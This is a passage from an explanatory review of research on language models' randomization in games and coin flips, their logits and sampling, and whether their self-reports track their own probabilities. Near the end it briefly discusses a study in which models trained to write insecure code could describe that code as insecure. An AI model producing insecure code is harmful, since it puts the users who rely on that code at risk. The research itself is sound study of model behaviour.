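Foster tested three small commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) and three open ones (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning). With reasoning but no tools, all six played Top 95% to 99.7% of the time when the top-left prize was eight times the base prize. A Column player who expected this could always play Right and earn nearly $200 a round instead of the equilibrium average of $150. Row's average would fall from $187.50 to about $100.

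The models often found the equilibrium. Foster read 68 replies chosen at random from games with the larger prizes. In every sampled reply from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, and from Claude Haiku 5.5 as Column, the model calculated the correct odds and then argued for a single action. In some replies, the model chose Right because it had the higher probability in the equilibrium. Yang and Zhang found the same step from "more probable" to "always" with stated percentages.

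Choosing one action isn't obviously a mistake here. If Column plays Left one time in eight, Top and Bottom both earn Row an average of $187.50, so Row earns as much on average by always playing Top as by randomizing. The prompt described a one-time decision and did not tell the model to randomize or even to earn as much as possible. A person playing once against a stranger could reasonably pick one action without randomizing.

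Anyone can send the same prompt to the same model a hundred times and count the answers, whereas a stranger can't replay a person's decision. A choice that looks like a single decision from within one run is therefore part of a pattern that an opponent can learn. Foster measured this danger by using half of the replies to each prompt to find the opponent's best action and the other half to see what that action would earn.

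Averaging over several prompts can also make predictable choices look random. When the large prize was only twice the base prize, Gemma 4 as Row chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. Foster listed each action first in half the prompts, so Gemma 4 chose Top exactly 50% of the time, which is the equilibrium share.

### Will a model use a random number if it has one?

Foster used a second task to test random choice separately from strategy. It had no opponent and told the model to choose an action with a stated probability. Without a tool, the models almost always chose the more likely action when the odds were uneven, as in earlier studies. When Foster offered them a function that returns a random number between 0 and 1, they used it in nearly every decision. Their average errors fell from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0, about what chance alone would produce.

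The same function was available in the game, but the models had to decide whether a random number would help. The second column of the table shows how often each model used it when the large prize was four or eight times the base prize (for Gemini, only eight times). The third column, based on Foster's estimates, shows the approximate rise in Row's share of Top each time the prize doubled, which should have been zero. The last column shows the average error in both roles.

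| Model | Drew a number | Rise in Top per doubling | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | nearly always | 1 point | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 3 points | 4.8 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | 1 point | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.8 | 62% | 10 points | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 13 points | 12.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 7% | 24 points | 19.1 |

Without the tool, the rise per doubling was between 23 and 25 points for every model, so access to random numbers barely changed Gemma 4's result. Yet when the large prize was twice the base prize, which makes the two actions equally attractive, Gemma 4 drew a number in 98% of its decisions and Gemini did so every time. These models seem to have used random numbers to break ties and treated them as unnecessary when the prize made one action more attractive.

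Nemotron had a different problem. It drew numbers in most decisions and played Top about as often as it should have, but its choices as Column were still far from the equilibrium, probably because it used the wrong odds to convert many of the numbers into choices.

With the tool available, an opponent who had learned a model's habits could still earn about 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against Nemotron, Qwen3.8, Gemini or Gemma 4. Foster found no gain distinguishable from chance against Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna. These two differ from Gemma 4 mostly in the decision to randomize, since all six models could use a random number accurately when the prompt stated the odds. Foster notes that Lingyu Yang studied strategic randomization in 2025 by having the system supply the random choices, which also keeps a poor draw from obscuring a good decision.

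Putting the right odds in the prompt, if they are known, is therefore a safer way to have a model play such a game than supplying only the tool.

### Opponents that look for patterns

In most of these studies, the researchers calculated what an opponent could have gained, but Misaki and Akiba had a model play 100-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against ten bots written to find and exploit patterns. The bots could see all of both players' earlier moves, while the model could see none, so each of its moves was an independent call.

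The model lost consistently when the prompt let it choose freely. When prompted to choose at random, it did better but still lost points to the bots. With String Seed of Thought, in which the model writes a random string and computes its move from it, its average score was close to zero. Choosing each of the three moves with equal probability should average zero against any opponent, though chance alone would typically move the score of a single match by about eight points either way.

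West and Potts made the test harder by giving the opponent program the model's probabilities for its next move. Each model played 500 ten-round games, with the earlier rounds included in the prompt. Post-trained models did worse than base models, partly because every post-trained model, in some rounds, gave one move a higher probability than the base models ever did. A model that is unpredictable on average can still lose heavily in rounds where one move is nearly certain, because this opponent can identify those rounds from the probabilities.

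### Are people any better?

People are poor randomizers too, and in one early comparison they did no better than the models. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024), people and three OpenAI models played 100 rounds of a heads-or-tails game. The player won a round if a simple program failed to predict their choice. The program used patterns in the player's earlier choices, so if tails had usually followed two heads, it could guess tails the next time two heads came up.

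Ten volunteers with technical backgrounds played 44 games between them. Both the people and the models had instructions to be random.

| Player | Rounds won | Games that passed a randomness test |
|---|---|---|
| Random number generator | 50% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 19% |
| People | 33% | 7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 33% | 25% |

The program predicted about two thirds of the choices made by people and by GPT-4 Turbo. More of the models' sequences than of the people's passed the randomness test, which checks whether choices look independent of each other, but that made little difference to the models' results. Without the instruction to be random, the models won almost no rounds. The models are old and the group of volunteers was small, so the exact ranking means little now.

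Foster's game is based on a 2001 experiment by Goeree and Holt, in which people were also swayed by the large prize. When it was eight times the base prize, 96% of them played Top, in the same range as the six models. But when probabilities are stated, people tend to spread their choices roughly in proportion to the odds, whereas Gemma 4 chose the more likely action every time.

Foster also points to laboratory games in which a group's combined choices came close to equilibrium although the individual players' choices did not. This can happen when one person plays too much rock and another too much paper, so that an opponent who meets a new person each time can't exploit either habit. Copies of one model don't balance each other this way, so whatever an opponent learns against one copy may work against all the others that receive a similar prompt. Experience also seems to help people, since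 professional tennis players and soccer penalty takers come closer to the right mix than laboratory subjects.

### Can adapting to an opponent make up for poor randomizing?

Adapting works well against an opponent who is predictable and doesn't react. Against the 50/30/20 player, always playing paper earns an average of 30 points over 100 rounds, while perfectly random play averages zero. This strategy requires no randomness, only enough earlier rounds to spot the preference for rock. The language-model player in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a model to predict the opponent's next move and chooses its own move accordingly.

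Predicting the opponent's next move is less reliable when the opponent is adapting too. A model that plays paper because it expects rock will lose to an opponent who anticipates this and plays scissors. The model could anticipate the scissors and play rock, but the opponent could anticipate that as well, and neither can be sure of staying a step ahead. Choosing each move at random a third of the time doesn't lose on average to any of these strategies.

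The model also needs a record of earlier rounds. In the patrol test, an attacker could draw on earlier rounds, but each call to the agent was independent, so the agent couldn't have noticed that the attacker was concentrating on server A.

A model that can see its earlier choices may use them in a way that makes its play easier to predict. In one part of the experiment without an opponent, Foster had models make ten choices in a row at 50/50 odds and showed them their earlier choices. Five of the six models then chose each action about half the time, but they switched actions from one choice to the next 80% to 99% of the time. An opponent who always guessed that the model would switch would be right just as often.

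Predicting its opponent better doesn't protect a model if the opponent has a copy of it and can see the same history. If the model nearly always makes the same move after a given history, the opponent can run the copy to learn that move in advance. The copy will also make the same forecast of the opponent, however accurate that forecast is. Only a random draw that the opponent can't reproduce protects against this.

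A player can combine the two approaches by adapting the odds to the opponent and still choosing each move at random. Against the 50/30/20 player, for example, a model could play paper in half the rounds and choose among the three moves with equal probability in the rest. It would then play rock one sixth of the time, paper two thirds and scissors one sixth. It would earn 0.15 points a round, half what it would earn by always playing paper. If the opponent noticed and switched to scissors, it would lose 0.5 points a round instead of 1. But this only works if the model can play paper with a probability of two thirds, and most current models need an outside source of random numbers to do that.

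## What do the failures show about access to the sampling process?

The failures could suggest that models lack one of several kinds of access to their own sampling. When GPT-4o answers heads in 85% of coin flips, the network might lack information about the random draw, or about the temperature. The model might also treat a request for certain odds as a request for the most likely answer, or settle on an answer in its reasoning before it writes the final word. These explanations predict different results, so experiments can test them.

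### The draw happens outside the network

No ordinary language model can see the random number its sampler will draw next, so this lack of access can't explain why some models flip a coin much better than others. To act as a fair coin, a network has to give Heads and Tails equal logits, which it can do without knowing that number.

In tests by Jang and colleagues, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B split its coin flips about 55/45 and the base version of Mistral 7B about 61/39. Neither model had more information about the draw than GPT-4o had. Fine-tuning has also made models' random choices almost even without giving them access to the sampler's random numbers. The sampler supplies the randomness and the model only has to supply the right probabilities, as Jang and colleagues put it; GPT-4o's logits were already wrong before sampling.

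Seeing earlier draws helps a model balance the totals in a list, but a single fair draw needs no balancing. Models also do well when the prompt supplies a random number. This doesn't show that they need access to the random draw, because a supplied number leaves only one right answer and the model never has to produce a probability of 0.30.

### The network has no information about the temperature

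Equal probabilities stay equal at any temperature above 0, so temperature can't explain bias in coin flips or random digits. It could distort a 70/30 target, because at a temperature of 0.6 a network with exactly the right probabilities would produce a split of about 80/20. But Jang and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and GPT-4o still answered A every time.

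Perhaps GPT-4o's logits do contain the right odds, but on a scale that would suit a much higher temperature. If two options have target probabilities *p_1* and *p_2*, and their logits differ by *g*, the temperature that would give the right ratio is

*T* = *g* / ln(*p_1*/*p_2*)

For a 70/30 target, ln(7/3) is 0.847, so a gap of 14 would need a temperature of 14/0.847, or about 16.5. The table applies the formula to the gaps Jang and colleagues measured, assuming the two highest logits belong to the two most likely options.

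| Target | Gap between the top two logits | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50/30/20 | 3.75 | 7.3 |
| 70/30 | 14.75 | 17.4 |
| 40/30/15/10/5 | over 16 | over 55 |
| 50/50, with three other options forbidden | 9.21 | none |

A mistaken assumption about the temperature can't explain these logits. If the scale were the only problem, the last column would have the same number in every row, but the required temperatures are very different. No temperature works for the 50/50 target, because dividing a gap of 9.21 by any number never gives zero.

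### The instruction selects a winner

Jang and colleagues tested how GPT-4o was using the percentages by reversing them. They made 200 calls with each version of the prompt:

| Prompt | Answered A | Answered B |
|---|---|---|
| A 70%, B 30% | 200 | 0 |
| A 30%, B 70% | 0 | 200 |
| No percentages | 200 | 0 |

In the last row, the model chose A even without percentages, so the result in the first row alone could have been a habit. The second row shows that the percentages had an effect, because they overcame the habit. But they determined only which answer the model gave, not how often it gave it.

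The logits fit this explanation, since asking for a mixture put more of the probability on one option. Without percentages, the logit for A was 6.5 higher than the logit for B, which makes A about 665 times as probable. A request for 70/30 should have narrowed the gap to 0.85, but it widened the gap to 14.75, which makes A about 2.5 million times as probable. With the 40/30/15/10/5 target, the logits of the top two options were tied until the researchers added the percentages, which widened the gap to more than 16.

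Another prompt asked for 1 and 5 equally often, and never 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o answered 1 in all 200 calls, which obeyed the ban but not the even split. The ban can be checked in a single reply, but the split can only be seen across many replies. A model that checks only whether its current answer is acceptable would therefore produce this result.

The same pattern appeared in 2024, when Lovering and colleagues measured the probabilities that language models gave to the next word in short stories about chance. In one story, Tommy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7%, but the correct probability is about 50.3%. On such problems, always giving the more numerous color 70% came closer to the correct probabilities on average than any of the 12 post-trained models did.

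But models don't always use the numbers to decide which option to favor. When GPT-4o mini had to choose between purple and white marbles, and the story mentioned purple first, it favored purple in all 100 combinations of numbers tested, including the half in which white was more numerous.

Some models do come close to a requested split. When asked for 70/30, GPT-5.4 answered A in 77% of calls, and the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B came within two percentage points of the target. Llama's result might be a coincidence, since the same model's coin flips were about 91/9. A model that happened to choose A 70% of the time would hit the target without using the percentages. Reversing the percentages would show whether Llama's split follows the instruction, but Jang and colleagues report that test only for GPT-4o.

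On four of the five targets in one set of tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the same as a model that always gives the same answer. It varied its answers on the fifth, which put 40% on each of the two end options and 10% on two of the options between them. Its distance from that target was 0.24, so no option can have made up more than 64% of its answers. The tie between the two most likely options doesn't explain this by itself, because heads and tails are also tied, and Claude always chose the same side of the coin.

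These models, especially GPT-4o, often pick the most likely option, but not all of them are limited to this on every prompt.

### The choice comes before the final word

A chain of thought can determine the answer before the final token, so logits need careful interpretation. But it doesn't explain the bias, which remained when Gu and colleagues turned reasoning off and got worse for Qwen3.

Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, avoided the problem by telling GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek chat model to respond only with the result. They ran ten prompts such as "Flip a coin", first unchanged and then with words such as "fair" or "uniformly at random" added. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to its answer, before and after the addition. The last column gives the probability an answer would have if all outcomes were equally likely.

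| Request | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 1.0, then 0.999 | 1.0, then 0.998 | 0.5 |
| Die | 0.96, then 0.92 | 0.3, then 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Playing card | 0.4, then 0.13 | 0.6, then 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Shakespeare play | 0.66, then 0.2 | 0.98, then 0.4 | 0.03 |
| Month and day | 0.36, then 0.03 | 0.6, then 0.6 | 0.003 |

The word "fair" barely affected the models' coin flips. Even a temperature of 2 would lower a 0.999 probability of heads only to about 0.97. Yet both models could explain the correct odds when they had room for a longer answer.

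Adding a request for randomness to the prompt had a much larger effect on GPT-4.1 when there were many options. Such a request can evidently flatten a model's probabilities, though not by the right amount. DeepSeek was less consistent, and its probability of choosing the 7 of hearts rose to almost 1 when the prompt asked for a card uniformly at random.

These averages come from only five responses per prompt, and some may not cover the whole answer. DeepSeek rolled a 4 every time, although its average probability without the word "fair" was only 0.3. At that probability, five 4s in a row would happen about once in 400 attempts. The coin results are easier to trust because the probabilities and the answers agree.

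When a model reasons before answering, its reasoning text can determine the answer. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o five tasks in which it made up a number between 0 and 1 before choosing. In three of them, the number determined the choice almost every time, so the failure to choose randomly had already happened when the model made up the number. In the other two, the model mostly ignored the number.

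### Certain at every step, but right in total

Near-certain tokens can still produce the right frequencies. In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to write lists of numbers in requested proportions. They compared those proportions with each model's probabilities at each step and with the finished list.

The researchers found two groups of models, which they call D-models (for deterministic) and E-models (for exploratory). D-models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and DeepSeek-V3, generally gave the most likely next number an average probability above 0.9. E-models, such as Mistral Small and GPT-4o, spread their probability more widely.

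One target assigned 70% to one number and 10% to each of three others. The other target was flatter, with 20% on one number and 10% on each of eight others. The table shows average distances from the targets, converted to total variation distance.

| Models | 70% target, each step | 70% target, finished list | Flat target, each step | Flat target, finished list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-models | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
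| E-models | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.14 |

On the flat target, the D-models' probabilities at each step were far from the requested ones, yet their lists were slightly closer to the target than the E-models' lists. The sequence 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 3, 2, 4, 2, 2 shows how this can happen. Exactly 70% of its numbers are 2s, and a model could write it while giving each number a probability close to 1.

The researchers tested whether D-models keep their totals right by correcting shortfalls as they go. If they did, the probability of a 3 would rise at the next step whenever a list had too few 3s so far. The correlation between shortfalls and changes in probability was below 0.1, so the researchers suggest that D-models plan the whole list instead.

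That evidence is weak, because the correlation would be low even for perfect balancing. A list of 200 coin flips that strictly alternates between heads and tails, with each flip certain, would have a correlation of only about 0.2, because the shortfall after each head shrinks as the list grows while the probability of tails keeps switching between 0 and 1. So the D-models could still be balancing their totals as they write.

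GPT-4o's place among the E-models is more informative because it spread its probability over several numbers in these lists, whereas its logits for a single 70/30 draw were 14.75 apart. The prompts and targets differed, but the same network can evidently produce intermediate probabilities in some contexts. It lacks a reliable way to do so when a prompt asks for one draw.

Gu, Pang and colleagues also looked inside five open models. A network processes text in a series of layers, and the team converted the state after each layer into probabilities for the next number. In four of the models, the probabilities were fairly even in the early layers, and one number became more likely than the rest near the end. The preference for that number therefore arises in the network's calculation, before the sampler acts. The early evenness may only mean that those layers haven't yet determined the answer,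 so it doesn't show that the network first had a fair distribution and then lost it.

### Would good randomizing show self-knowledge?

A model could also randomize well without any information about its own sampling. Training can teach a network to give Heads and Tails equal logits whenever a prompt mentions a coin, and those logits could reflect only the fact that heads and tails are equally common. The sampler turns the equal logits into random answers. If someone ran the model at temperature 0, its answers would stop varying, but the network's calculation would be the same.

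Conversely, a model might predict its own answers correctly without being able to change its logits, much as someone can know that they blush easily and still be unable to stop.

Jang and colleagues came close to testing whether a model that could perfectly predict its own output frequencies could correct them. They put GPT-4o's measured frequencies in the prompt and told it to match the target. Its coin flips became less biased, but it still answered A every time for a 70/30 target, and its distance from an even choice among five numbers fell only from 0.74 to 0.66. A network may use information in a prompt differently from information it has about itself, but there is no obvious reason to expect the latter to give much better control.

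Better evidence would come from a model that adjusted its logits to the sampling temperature. If the prompt truthfully said that the temperature was 0.5, a model aiming for 70/30 should halve the logit gap between the two options from 0.85 to 0.42, and leave the logits for a fair coin equal. A model that could do this at temperatures absent from its training would be using information about sampling rather than just repeating learned odds. It might still be applying a general rule about temperature without being able to report its own probabilities.

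### Do self-reports follow a model's own probabilities?

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested models' self-reports on grammar and word choice, where researchers can compare a model's answers directly with the probabilities it assigns to pieces of text.

Take the sentences "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". The researchers first measured how much more probable the model made one sentence than the other:

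direct preference = ln *P*(sentence 1) − ln *P*(sentence 2)

They then asked which was the better English sentence, 1 or 2, and measured the model's preference between the two replies:

reported preference = ln *P*("1") − ln *P*("2")

The model was asked about each pair of sentences in both orders, and the results were averaged to cancel any tendency to choose the first option. If a model's reports draw on its own probabilities, then across many pairs its reported preferences should be strong where its direct preferences are strong.

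A correlation between a model's reports and its probabilities is not enough to show self-knowledge. Models trained on similar text have similar preferences, so one model's reports might match another's probabilities just as well. Researchers therefore compared 21 open models with one another, including copies of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random seed used in training. If a model has special access to its own probabilities, its reports should match those probabilities better than they match a near-identical model's.

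The models usually favored the grammatical sentence both in their answers and in the probabilities they assigned, so they could understand the questions. But on the 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed, the correlation between the preferences they reported and those measured from their probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. Once the researchers accounted for how similar two models' probabilities were, a model's reports matched its own probabilities no better than they matched another model's. A second experiment, on which of two words better continued a text, had the same result. It included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which have no correct answer that could make all the models agree.

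The test is careful, but it has two weaknesses as a test of self-knowledge. First, the sample questions are about which sentence or continuation is better, not which one the model would write, and a model with perfect access to its probabilities might reasonably ignore them when judging grammar. Second, near-identical models have almost the same probabilities, so special access could hardly give one an advantage over the other. Comparisons between less similar models leave more room for an advantage, but none appeared in those either.

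Binder and colleagues found more favorable evidence. After training, GPT-4o and Llama each predicted its own responses better than the other model did. Because this held in both directions, it can't be explained by one model simply being a better predictor or easier to predict. Song and colleagues object that the two models were very different, so a more similar model might have done as well as the model itself. The objection is fair, since the result can't show what a near-identical model would have done. The training may also have created an ability that the untrained models in Song's study lacked.

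Other evidence is also mixed. Jang and colleagues cite Kadavath and others (2022) and Lin and others (2022) as evidence that models can assess their own knowledge and express well-calibrated uncertainty. Lovering and colleagues cite Yona and others (2024), who found that models struggle to put their internal uncertainty into words. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models might do better than the ones they tested.

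Song and colleagues also discuss a 2025 study by Betley and others, who trained models to write insecure code. The models could then say that their code was insecure, although they had not been trained to describe it. Song and colleagues suggest that the original training text may already have linked such code with such descriptions. Even if the models did learn something about themselves, it was a general tendency. A model can correctly report that its code is insecure without estimating how often it is, but predicting its own coin flips requires estimating a probability.
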